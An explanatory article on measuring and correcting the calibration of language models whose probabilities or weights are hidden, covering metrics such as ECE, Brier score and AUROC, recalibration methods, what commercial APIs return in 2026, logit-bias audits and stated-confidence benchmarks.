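# Calibrating language models whose weights are closed or too large to fine-tune

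## What does it mean for a language model to be calibrated, and how is it measured?

A language model is calibrated when its confidence in its answers matches how often they are right. For example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. Similarly, a weather forecaster's "70% chance of rain" is a good forecast only if it rains on about seven in ten such days. The score that Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950 is still commonly used on language models.

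A method for correcting miscalibrated networks that takes little compute has existed since 2017, but it works on numbers inside the model. Companies that sell access to language models mostly hide those numbers and return only text. Other developers publish their models' weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, but the largest of these models have hundreds of billions of weights or more, and researchers disagree about whether retraining them to give better confidence estimates is practical. People who want usable confidence estimates from such models instead ask the model how sure it is, ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree, or bring in a second model. Judging whether any of these methods works requires a definition of calibration and a way to measure it.

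### The definition

As a formula, calibration is the condition

P(correct | confidence = q) = q, for every q from 0 to 1.

The left side is the share of correct answers among those the model gives with confidence q. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss et al., 2017) points out that no finite test can check this condition exactly, because q can take any value on a continuous scale, so every measurement of calibration is an approximation.

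Calibration is a property of a set of answers, so a single wrong answer at 0.8 confidence doesn't violate it. One in five such answers should be wrong. Calibration also depends on which questions are in the set. A model can be calibrated on trivia and overconfident on mathematics, or look calibrated on a mixture of subjects because its overconfidence on one cancels its underconfidence on another.

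Calibration is different from accuracy. A model that is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated if it reports 0.7 confidence on every answer. Most people would rather have a model that is right 95% of the time, even if it is miscalibrated because it always reports 1.0.

Discrimination is a separate property, the ability of a confidence score to rank right answers above wrong ones, whatever the numerical values. The literature often conflates it with calibration. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) argue for calibration using two models that are each right 90% of the time, only one of which has confidence that flags its errors. That example mainly illustrates discrimination, because either model would be perfectly calibrated if it reported 0.9 on every answer, yet its confidence would flag no errors.

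Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense distinguish three signals of a model's confidence: the probabilities it computes for its words, the confidence it states when asked, and behaviour such as hedging or refusing to answer. The same model can be well calibrated by one signal and badly calibrated by another, so calling it "well calibrated" means little without specifying the signal. The standard corrections were developed for computed probabilities.

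### From logits to the probability of an answer

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities:

p(token k) = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The exponentials make every value positive, and the division makes the values add up to 1. For two candidates with logits of 2 and 0, the first gets a probability of e² / (e² + 1), or about 0.88.

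When a model answers a multiple-choice question with a single letter, calibrated next-token probabilities may be enough, because the probability of the token "B" is the model's confidence in answer B. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley et al., 2025) cites strong evidence that base models, which are trained only to predict text, are typically calibrated at the level of the next token. This is because the training loss is lowest, on average, when the predicted probabilities equal the true frequencies. A model that gave 70% to tokens that appeared 60% of the time could easily reduce its loss by lowering that probability.

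Confidence is harder to measure for longer answers because the probability of a sentence is the product of its token probabilities. Ten tokens at 0.9 each come to 0.35, so long sentences tend to score low whatever their content. A common remedy is to use the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.9 for the ten-token sentence. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) see little theoretical justification for this. Using this mean in effect assumes that long answers are no more uncertain than short ones, which is sometimes roughly true.

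A second complication is that one answer has many wordings. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model asked for the capital of France gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The likeliest wording has probability 0.5, yet the model's probability of answering Paris, in one form of words or another, is 0.9. In general,

p(meaning | question) = Σ p(wording | question), over all wordings with that meaning.

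Nobody can list every wording, so in practice this sum is an estimate from samples.

Splitting probability between wordings of the same answer can even change which answer gets the highest probability. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) describe GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, picking the most populous nation in North America by probability. It picks "USA" over "Canada", but picks "Canada" when the other option is written "U.S. of A.", because that wording is rare. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that the choice can't change as long as the probability on strings outside the options is smaller than the gap between the top two options, but the confidence figure can still be too low.

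Even after adding up the wordings, the 0.9 for Paris is the chance that the model will *write* an answer meaning Paris, which may differ from the chance that the answer is right. Nakkiran and colleagues tested how closely such probabilities match the share of answers that are right, using four sets of questions and models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They sampled many answers to each question, had another model reduce each one to a short form, and took the share of the most common answer as the confidence. Base models that replied in a word or a sentence were reliably well calibrated. Models that had undergone post-training, the later training that turns a base model into an assistant, were not, and neither were base models that reasoned step by step before answering. Commercial assistants are post-trained and many reason at length, so their users can seldom assume that even the true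 probabilities are well calibrated.

### The measures

All the usual measures need two inputs per answer: a confidence pᵢ between 0 and 1, and a label yᵢ that is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Tests with multiple-choice, short-answer or mathematical questions already supply the label, so developers could publish calibration figures with almost no extra work, but they mostly don't. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They present this as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases elsewhere. OpenAI's earlier GPT-4 report did include calibration results.

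A reliability diagram shows calibration visually. The analyst sorts answers into bins of similar confidence and plots each bin's accuracy, on the vertical axis, against its average confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below it indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. The diagram does not show how many answers each bin contains, so a point far from the diagonal may be based on only a few answers.

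Expected calibration error (ECE) compresses the diagram into a single number:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |acc(m) − conf(m)|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m, N is the total, and acc(m) and conf(m) are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. Zero is the best possible value.

ECE depends on how the answers are binned. Suppose a model assigns 0.9 confidence to half its answers and 0.7 to the other half, and 80% of each half are right. With separate bins, ECE is 0.1. With one wide bin, it is 0 because the two errors cancel. Very narrow bins can instead inflate ECE because each holds few answers. Of ten answers with a perfectly calibrated confidence of 0.8, seven or nine will often be right by chance, and ECE counts the deviation as calibration error. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width, while *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) uses ten bins with equal numbers of answers. Small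 differences in ECE between papers therefore carry little information.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

Brier = (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true probability. If an answer has a 0.7 chance of being right, a reported confidence of p has an expected score of (p − 0.7)² + 0.21. Reporting 0.7 gives 0.21, and reporting either 0.9 or 0.5 gives 0.25.

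*EpiCaR* (2026) notes that the Brier score splits into calibration, resolution and uncertainty. The calibration part is a squared version of the gap that ECE measures. Resolution is the spread of accuracy between confidence levels, and it lowers the score. Uncertainty is a(1 − a), where a is the overall accuracy, so comparing the scores of models with different accuracy can mislead. A model that is right 95% of the time and reports 0.95 on everything scores about 0.05. A model that is right 64% of the time cannot come near that unless its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones very well.

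AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination alone. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. AUROC is the share of such bets that win, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect ranking. Only the order of the scores matters, so halving every confidence leaves AUROC unchanged.

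### One hundred answers

For example, a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers at 0.9 confidence, and 42 of them are right. It gives the other 40 at 0.6 confidence, and 22 of them are right. Overall, it gets 64 questions right.

The accuracy of the 0.9 group is 42/60 = 0.70, and that of the 0.6 group is 22/40 = 0.55. Both points fall below the diagonal of a reliability diagram, so the model is overconfident. ECE is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by group size, which here is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14.

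For the Brier score, each of the 42 right answers at 0.9 adds 0.01, and each of the 18 wrong ones adds 0.81. At 0.6, each of the 22 right answers adds 0.16, and each of the 18 wrong ones adds 0.36. The sum is 0.42 + 14.58 + 3.52 + 6.48 = 25, and dividing by the 100 answers gives 0.25. Reporting 0.5 for every answer would give the same score.

AUROC compares each of the 64 right answers with each of the 36 wrong ones, which makes 2,304 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 42 × 18 = 756 pairs, and another 1,152 are ties. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC is (756 + 576) / 2,304, or about 0.58, a little better than guessing.

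Now throw the model's confidence away and give every answer 0.64. Average confidence equals accuracy, so ECE falls to 0. The Brier score improves as well, to 0.64 × 0.36 = 0.23. By both measures the confidence has got better, although it no longer holds any information about which answers to check. Only AUROC, which drops to 0.5, registers the loss. A sensible correction would instead replace 0.9 with 0.70 and 0.6 with 0.55:

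| Confidence given | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 (original) | 0.14 | 0.250 | 0.58 |
| 0.64 on every answer | 0 | 0.230 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 and 0.55 (corrected) | 0 | 0.225 | 0.58 |

ECE does not distinguish the useless constant confidence from the sensible correction, and the Brier score barely does. AUROC is the same for the original and corrected confidence. No single metric is enough, and a claim of better calibration supported only by ECE deserves suspicion.

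In practice, models drift towards giving every answer the same confidence. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained an open model, Qwen3-8B, with a reward for calibrated confidence. ECE fell during training, but AUROC did not rise, because the model had only shifted its confidence among a few values it used often until the average matched its accuracy. *Know When You're Wrong* reports the reverse, with models whose confidence separated right from wrong answers well but whose ECE was still high.

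Researchers disagree about which measure should take priority. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) relies on AUROC because the confidence a model states is often on the wrong scale. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful in deployment, because a user reads the number and acts on it. The choice depends largely on the use. Someone who can check the least certain fifth of a model's answers needs only the ranking, whereas someone who must decide whether a 5% risk of error is acceptable needs the number to be accurate. Poor discrimination is harder to fix than a wrong scale, because a simple function of the score can correct the scale but cannot separate answers that share the same score.

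### The standard corrections

Recalibration means fitting a function that maps raw confidence to observed accuracy, without changing the model. The analyst fits the function on answers with known labels, then applies it to later answers. Guo and colleagues assume that the labelled questions come from the same distribution as the later ones.

**Temperature scaling** divides all the logits by one number, T, before the softmax. With logits of 2 and 0, the top candidate has probability 0.88. At T = 2 the logits become 1 and 0, and the probability falls to 0.73. A T above 1 lowers confidence, and a T below 1 raises it. The order of the candidates within a question never changes, so the model's answers and accuracy stay the same. The analyst picks the T that gives the correct labels the highest likelihood, a search that takes a fraction of a second. The method needs either the logits or the log-probabilities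 of all the candidates. Both give the same result because they differ only by a constant that the softmax cancels.

Platt scaling takes a single score z for each answer, usually a logit, and fits a logistic curve with two parameters, a and b. The new confidence is 1 / (1 + exp(−(az + b))). When there are two candidate answers and b is zero, Platt scaling reduces to temperature scaling.

**Histogram binning** sorts the labelled answers into bins by confidence, then replaces each confidence with the share of answers in its bin that were right. In the 100-answer example, this produces the corrected values of 0.70 and 0.55.

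**Isotonic regression** also takes the confidence as input. It fits a step function that never decreases, choosing the edges and heights of the steps to minimise squared error. It assumes that higher raw confidence never means lower accuracy, but otherwise it can follow a curve of any shape.

On the 100 answers, isotonic regression and Platt scaling also give 0.70 and 0.55. Platt scaling can match the two groups exactly because it has two parameters. Temperature scaling has only one, but it comes close. If we treat each confidence as a choice between right and wrong, a T of about 2.6 turns 0.9 into 0.70 and 0.6 into 0.54. All four methods look better here than they are, because they were fitted and tested on the same answers.

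Platt scaling dates from 1999 and the binning methods from shortly afterwards. Temperature scaling as a correction for modern neural networks comes from Guo and colleagues, who knew of no earlier use of it for calibration. They had noticed that newer image classifiers were more accurate than older ones and much more overconfident. Their explanation was that a large network, once it classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, can still reduce its training loss by becoming more confident. They then compared corrections on classifiers of images and text. Some of their results, as ECE in per cent:

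| Network and data | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Histogram binning | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet 110, CIFAR-100 (images) | 16.53 | 1.26 | 2.66 | 4.99 |
| ResNet 152, ImageNet (images) | 5.48 | 1.86 | 4.36 | 4.77 |
| DAN 3, 20 News (news articles) | 8.02 | 4.11 | 3.60 | 5.52 |
| TreeLSTM, SST Binary (film reviews) | 6.63 | 1.84 | 1.93 | 1.65 |

Temperature scaling, which has only one parameter, worked best on images and about as well as the alternatives on text. More flexible functions sometimes made calibration worse. Matrix scaling, an extension of Platt scaling whose parameters grow with the square of the number of classes, raised the ECE on CIFAR-100 from 16.53% to 25.49% because it overfitted the small labelled set.

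These networks were classifiers with fixed lists of classes, so the results do not automatically carry over to language models. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) applied corrections based on temperature scaling to language models and obtained competitive ECE but unsatisfactory AUROC. The fitted temperatures were mostly between 5 and 10. Temperatures that high lower confidence on every question and bring average confidence close to the model's average accuracy, which is nearly the same as the trick of assigning every answer a confidence of 0.64.

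A user can apply only the corrections whose inputs the service provides. Temperature scaling in its original form needs the logits or a full set of log-probabilities, which a text-only service does not return. Histogram binning, isotonic regression and Platt scaling need only one confidence score per answer, so they can work on a percentage that the model writes in its reply.

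## Which corrections stop working when a model is closed?

Researchers usually sort models into three levels of access. Users of a white-box model can read and change its weights and internal states. Users of a grey-box model can see some token probabilities but not the weights, and users of a black-box model see only text. *A Survey of Calibration Process for Black-Box LLMs* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2024) notes that methods for black-box models also work on white-box models, but few white-box methods work on black-box models.

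Three levels are too coarse for choosing a correction, because a service that returns twenty log-probabilities per token supports more than a service that returns one. A finer scale looks like this:

| The user can get | Still possible | Lost at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Everything, including retraining | Nothing |
| Hidden states | A classifier that reads them and predicts correctness | Fine-tuning, including LoRA |
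| All logits | Temperature scaling in its original form | Classifiers on hidden states |
| Log-probabilities of the top few tokens | Temperature scaling over a short list of options | Temperature scaling over the whole vocabulary |
| Log-probability of the written token only | Histogram binning, isotonic regression or Platt scaling on that number | Temperature scaling with three or more options |
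| Text only | The same three methods on a substitute score | Anything that starts from the model's own probabilities |

LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that takes fewer resources because it trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Hidden states are the numbers a model computes before its logits. Anyone who can read them nearly always has the weights too, so in practice the corrections in the first two rows both stop working when a model is closed. Those in the third row stop working too, because they need all the logits. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues wrote in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) that they knew of no production model whose service returned all of them.

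Much of temperature scaling survives with only a few log-probabilities. The differences between the options' logits are intact even when most of the vocabulary is missing. If all the options of a multiple-choice question appear in the returned list, the corrected confidence in option i is

pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T), summed over the options.

Suppose the service returns probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.05 and 0.01 for options A to D. After rescaling so that the four probabilities sum to 1, option A gets 0.73 at temperature T = 1 and 0.52 at T = 2. If the service leaves D out of the list, the user knows only that D's probability is no higher than the lowest one returned.

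If the user can see only one option's log-probability, temperature scaling still works for two options, because the other option has roughly the remaining probability. It doesn't work for four options, because it depends on how the remainder divides among the other three, which the user can't tell.

Platt scaling still works when users can see only a model's text, because it can be applied to a percentage written in the reply. Xie and colleagues class logistic calibration as unsuitable for black-box models because, they say, it needs internal access or fine-tuning, which is too strict for Platt scaling. Text-only users can't use the model's own probability as the score, though, and a substitute may be worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

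Token probabilities are also less useful for models that reason before they answer. By the time such a model writes "B", it has usually argued for B, and the token's probability depends on that argument:

p(B | question) = Σ p(reasoning | question) × p(B | question, reasoning), over all possible reasoning.

A reasoning model's reasoning might lead to B in half of its replies and to C in the other half, with the matching letter given a probability of 0.99 each time. The model's overall probability of answering B is then about 0.5, but a user who reads the answer's log-probability in one reply sees a probability of 0.99. Access to log-probabilities would therefore not be enough to calibrate a reasoning model.

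### What the services return in late 2026

OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, belongs in the bottom row of the table. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), the model, released on 3 September, supports neither log-probabilities nor custom temperature and top_p values. Temperature here is the number the service divides the logits by before sampling a token, and top_p limits sampling to the most likely tokens.

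OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion* warns that support for parameters depends on the model, "particularly for newer reasoning models". In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one user quotes the error to expect from the original GPT-5 models: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models." Another found that GPT-5.1 returned log-probabilities for up to five candidate tokens. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned one for the written token, but requests for two or more candidates failed with a server error. A later post reports that GPT-5.4 had begun to return twenty, while GPT-5.4 mini still failed. These tests are informal, and the behaviour changed while users were still posting, so a calibration method shouldn't depend on these results.

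Older models give more access to log probabilities. In another thread, *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a user confirms that GPT-4.1 nano accepted a request for those of the top twenty tokens. However, OpenAI has announced that it will shut down that model, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo on 23 October 2026. Much of the research on grey-box calibration used models of that generation.

Evidence on the other features is thinner. A set of third-party notes, *openai chat completions*, lists logit bias among the settings that cause an error on reasoning models up to GPT-5.2. Logit bias lets users raise or lower the score of chosen tokens. The same notes describe reasoning tokens as invisible in the output, so users can't check them for signs of doubt. Hosted fine-tuning, in which a customer uploads examples and the provider trains a private copy of the model, would restore some of what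 users lose without the weights. OpenAI has sold it for older models. Its changelog entries for the launches of GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna list endpoints for generating text but none for fine-tuning, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that fine-tuning is unavailable for these models.

Other companies set their own terms, but text-only access appears to be the norm. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) report in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* that only a fraction of public endpoints (each being one model as served by one provider) return log-probabilities. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2026) write in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* that users in most cases lack even the output logits.

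### Why providers withhold probabilities

Developers commonly cite competition and safety as reasons for keeping details of their models secret. Token probabilities matter to both because they carry information about the model. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues used ordinary paid access to recover the whole final layer of two small OpenAI models and the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo (the size of its internal representation). Nobody could run a copy of a model from its final layer alone, but the result raised the concern that later attacks would recover more. OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs in response.

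Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, report that most commercial providers now return a value only for each token the model writes, and no longer let users bias logits. They write in the abstract that this was "perhaps in response" to the attacks. The "perhaps" is sensible because Carlini and colleagues had direct knowledge of the changes at OpenAI and Google, but the other providers' motive is a guess. The description also fits OpenAI only roughly, since GPT-6 Astra returns less and GPT-4.1 nano returned more.

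Ellis and colleagues then found that one log-probability per written token can still be used to estimate a model's width, with an average error of 23% across 32 open models. Providers that take this seriously have a reason to withdraw the last log-probability too, so users probably can't count on access becoming wider again.

### Why a closed model needs correcting

Hidden probabilities would matter less if they were well calibrated, because a user could then sample a few answers and trust how often each one came up. Base models are often close to well calibrated, but post-training can make their calibration worse, probably because it rewards answers that people prefer.

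In its 2023 GPT-4 technical report, OpenAI measured the model's calibration on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects, using the probability the model gave each answer letter as its confidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 after it.

That evidence comes from one model and one kind of question. Nakkiran and colleagues later found a similar contrast across many models, which is better evidence for a general pattern, although they measured agreement between sampled answers rather than the probability of an answer letter.

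Temperature scaling might easily repair the kind of damage that post-training did to GPT-4's calibration, but it requires access to the logits. Users of a model that returns only text can't try it, and they can't measure the damage either. Repeating OpenAI's comparison on GPT-6 Astra would require token probabilities from before and after post-training, and OpenAI offers customers neither. People outside the companies that make the largest commercial models therefore don't know whether post-training still harms calibration this much.

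### Auditing hidden probabilities with logit bias

Some services hide a model's probabilities but let users shift them with logit bias, which adds a chosen number to a token's logit before the model picks its next token. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues, 2026) uses logit bias to measure the calibration of a model that returns only text.

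Their method needs questions with two possible answers, such as whether a statement is true or false. The prompt tells the model to reply with A for one answer and B for the other. If the model gives A probability p, the logit of A exceeds the logit of B by ln(p / (1 − p)). At p = 0.8, this gap is ln 4, or 1.386, so if the user adds −1.386 to the logit of A, A stays ahead only if its original probability was above 0.8. In general, adding a bias of −ln(t / (1 − t)) to the logit of A tests whether p is at least t.

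The model must always choose the token with the highest score, which usually means setting the temperature to zero. It must also write only A or B, which Plaud and colleagues ensure by adding 50 to both logits. This raises both logits far above those of all other tokens without changing the gap between them.

Repeated queries on one question could narrow down p, but this would take several calls per question. Plaud and colleagues instead ask about each question once, at a single threshold, and combine the results over many questions. They never learn the model's confidence in any particular answer, but they can still estimate the calibration measures for the whole set.

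The Brier score shows how this works. For each statement, the analyst draws a threshold t at random between 0 and 1 and tests whether p, now the probability of "true", reaches it. The statement scores 2(1 − t) if it is true and p fell short, 2t if it is false and p reached the threshold, and 0 otherwise. Averaged over all thresholds, a true statement scores

∫ₚ¹ 2(1 − t) dt = (1 − p)²,

which is exactly its Brier score. A false statement averages p², which is also correct. Any single result is a poor estimate, but the errors cancel over a large set.

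The random thresholds make the estimates noisier. For the Brier score, they add at most 1/(3N) to the variance of the estimate, where N is the number of questions. With 1,000 questions, that corresponds to a standard error of up to 0.018. In the earlier example with 100 answers, the original and corrected confidence had Brier scores of 0.250 and 0.225, a difference that might be hard to detect even with 1,000 questions.

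Calibration error has to be calculated differently. The analyst divides the questions into groups and tests each group at its own threshold. Suppose 50% of the statements in one group have a p of at least 0.8, and 30% of those in another have a p of at least 0.9. About 20% of all statements then lie between the two thresholds, although nobody knows which ones. Suppose also that 41% of the statements in the first group are both true and above its threshold, compared with 27% in the second. About 14% of all statements are then true and lie between the thresholds. The accuracy in that range is 14/20 = 0.70, but the average confidence is roughly 0.85, so the model is overconfident there.

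This estimate improves slowly with more data. In simulations of a perfectly calibrated model, the mean squared error fell roughly as N^(−2/5), compared with N^(−2/3) when the probabilities were visible. At those rates, cutting the error tenfold takes about 300 times as many questions when the probabilities are hidden and about 30 times as many when they are visible.

Plaud and colleagues also used the same answers to fit a temperature, which on average recovered over 98% of the improvement that ordinary temperature scaling achieved with full access to the probabilities. They suggest that users then set this temperature in the API. Users would still receive only text, so the corrected probabilities would show up only in how often each answer appeared over repeated samples.

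All the language-model tests used four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the researchers could check the results against the true probabilities. They ran 4,000 queries with actual logit biases, and every reply matched the prediction. For the large experiments, they instead calculated what the replies would have been. With one query per question, their estimate of calibration error was more accurate in six of eight model-dataset pairs than estimates from either asking the model for a percentage or sampling one answer. Both exceptions involved Qwen 2.5, whose probabilities were mostly close to 0 or 1.

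In these experiments, a model's confidence that a statement was true also depended partly on the format of the question. Swapping which letter stood for "true" changed the probability of the same answer by an average of 23 percentage points in Mistral 7B and 20 in Llama 3.1 8B. Plaud and colleagues assigned the letters at random so that the preference for one letter would average out.

Nobody has yet shown the audit working on a commercial service, and it can't work where the provider has removed logit bias. If Ellis and colleagues are right, most providers have now removed it. The audit faces another obstacle on GPT-6 Astra, where users can't set the temperature and so can't make the model always choose its top token. The audit is probably most useful for older or smaller hosted models that still accept both parameters.

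### When the model changes

Any correction fitted to a closed model depends on the same model answering later questions. In the example with 100 answers, the correction replaced 0.9 with 0.70. If an update raises the accuracy of those answers to 85%, the old correction leaves their confidence 15 percentage points too low. The replies may look the same, so the user won't notice without checking new answers against known labels.

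Providers announce some model changes. OpenAI's chat-latest name points to whichever model ChatGPT currently uses, and the company replaced that model in June, August and October 2026. On 25 September, OpenAI fixed a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and Luna processed images, without changing the models' names, and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations.

Choosing a dated version of a model gives a correction some protection, but only until that version is shut down. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 has a shutdown date of 11 December 2026, so a correction fitted on its first day would last 16 months at most. In early October 2026, OpenAI's reference page listed only undated names for the GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models.

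Other changes come without notice. Chauvin and colleagues cite faults in Anthropic's infrastructure that made Claude's responses worse in 2025. The faults went undetected for weeks and, at their peak, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Chauvin and colleagues also cite three incidents that year in which altered system prompts, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, changed the behaviour of xAI's Grok on X. Zhu and colleagues warn that providers may quietly substitute a fine-tuned model or a quantized one, which stores its weights at lower precision to save money.

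Users can monitor for such changes cheaply. Where log-probabilities are available, a shift in their average is a sensitive signal. Chauvin, in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, puts the cost of hourly checks on GPT-4.1 at $0.14 a year. For services that return only text, Chauvin and colleagues look for short prompts where the two most likely tokens have almost the same probability. At the lowest temperature, even a slight change to the model can break this near-tie and alter the mix of replies. They easily found such prompts on most of the 131 endpoints they tried, and the method cost about a thirtieth as much as the next-cheapest text-only method. It depends on a low temperature, so it may not work on models that fix the temperature, such as GPT-6 Astra.

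An alarm from either method means only that the model has changed. The user has to score a fresh batch of answers with known labels to find out whether its calibration is better, worse or the same.

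## How good is the confidence a model states when asked?

Someone who gets only text from a model can still ask it to state its confidence as a percentage. This stated confidence takes a few extra tokens and is available from any chat model. It also refers to the meaning of the answer, whereas a token probability refers to one particular wording. But the model produces the percentage by predicting tokens, like the rest of its text, so nothing guarantees that it matches the model's accuracy.

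### Ways of asking

The simplest method is to ask the model for one number along with its answer. A prompt containing a question with four options might end with "Reply with one letter and the probability, from 0 to 100, that it is correct", and a typical reply would be "B, 85". Some prompts also explain the scale, for example that 25 means a random guess among four options.

A prompt can instead ask for several candidate answers with a probability for each, as Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) did in *Just Ask for Calibration*. This is meant to lower the confidence the model states in its first answer by making it assign probability to others as well.

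If a question comes with a fixed list of options, the model can give each option a probability so that they add up to 1. For an open question, the model's list of candidate answers also needs a "none of the above" entry, because every candidate may be wrong. If the model's three best guesses have probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 of being right, scaling them to add up to 1 without that entry would raise the first to 0.57.

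Xiong, Hu and colleagues tried several prompts that make the model reason before it rates its answer (*Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, 2023). One asks for step-by-step reasoning, then the answer and a confidence. Another shows the model its answer in a fresh conversation and asks how likely it is to be correct, because people often find other people's mistakes more easily than their own. They also asked for a confidence in each reasoning step and multiplied the results. Five steps at 0.95 each give 0.77, so multiplying lowers confidence in long arguments, perhaps too much when the steps tend to be right or wrong together.

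Finally, the model can choose from a list of phrases such as "likely" or "almost certain", which the researcher converts to numbers. Tian and colleagues tried two conversions, one based on a survey of what people take such phrases to mean and the other on how often the answers with each phrase were right. The second method is histogram binning with phrases as the bins, so it needs labelled answers.

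### Two early results

Tian and colleagues tested models trained on human feedback, including ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude, on three sets of fairly short factual questions. The models' stated confidence was usually better calibrated than their own probabilities, often with about half the expected calibration error (ECE). However, the researchers estimated those probabilities from ten sampled answers per question, which is a coarse measurement.

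A month later, Xiong and colleagues reported that models were badly overconfident. Most of the stated numbers were between 80% and 100%, whatever the question. With the simplest prompt, average ECE over eight tests was 0.52 for GPT-3, 0.38 for GPT-3.5 and 0.18 for GPT-4. Stated confidence was also poor at separating right answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs of 0.51, 0.55 and 0.63 respectively.

These findings are compatible. Tian and colleagues compared stated confidence with an alternative, while Xiong and colleagues compared it mainly with perfect calibration. Stated confidence can be much better than a bad alternative and still be too high. Their tests also differed, because Xiong and colleagues included mathematics and law, as well as models such as GPT-3 that were weak even then. They also reported AUROC, which revealed a problem that ECE can miss.

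The prompt made a large difference. These are averages for GPT-3.5 over the five tests on which Xiong and colleagues reported all three prompts:

| Prompt | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| One number | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| Reasoning, then one number | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| Several guesses with probabilities | 0.18 | 0.65 |

Tian and colleagues' approach of asking for several guesses cut ECE by more than half. Having the model reason before answering also lowered ECE, but mainly because its answers improved while its stated confidence stayed the same. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4 with reasoning gave 100% confidence to every answer and was right 93.6% of the time. Its ECE was low, at 0.064, but because every answer had the same confidence, the scores could not be used to identify the wrong ones.

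No prompt was best in every case. Asking for several guesses worked best on GPT-3.5, but asking the model to rate the answer in a fresh conversation helped more consistently on GPT-4, where all the gains were smaller. This ranking from 2023 probably doesn't carry over to today's models, so it makes sense to test a few prompts on the model being used.

### Frontier models on ConfidenceBench

Developers rarely publish calibration figures, so much of the evidence on recent models comes from outside researchers. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) tested 15 configurations of commercial models, including GPT-5 at three levels of reasoning effort. Its 200 private questions have four options each and cover spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, the exact wording of well-known books, and facts that a model can't know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid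 on a certain day. Each model answered every question three times and gave one number from 0 to 100 as its confidence.

The table below shows some of the results. The last column, calculated from the accuracy, gives the Brier score each model would get if its confidence in every answer equalled its overall accuracy. A model with a Brier score lower than this gains something from varying its confidence.

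| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score at constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.760 | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.827 | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| GPT-5, standard effort | 0.766 | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| GPT-5, low effort | 0.749 | 0.078 | 0.141 | 0.188 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.690 | 0.096 | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.673 | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
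| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.694 | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.553 | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied on the Brier score. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right more often, but Claude's stated confidence was more useful, lowering its score by 44% relative to giving every answer the same confidence, compared with 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro's stated confidence, used without adjustment, scored no better than a constant 0.69, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's scored much worse than a constant.

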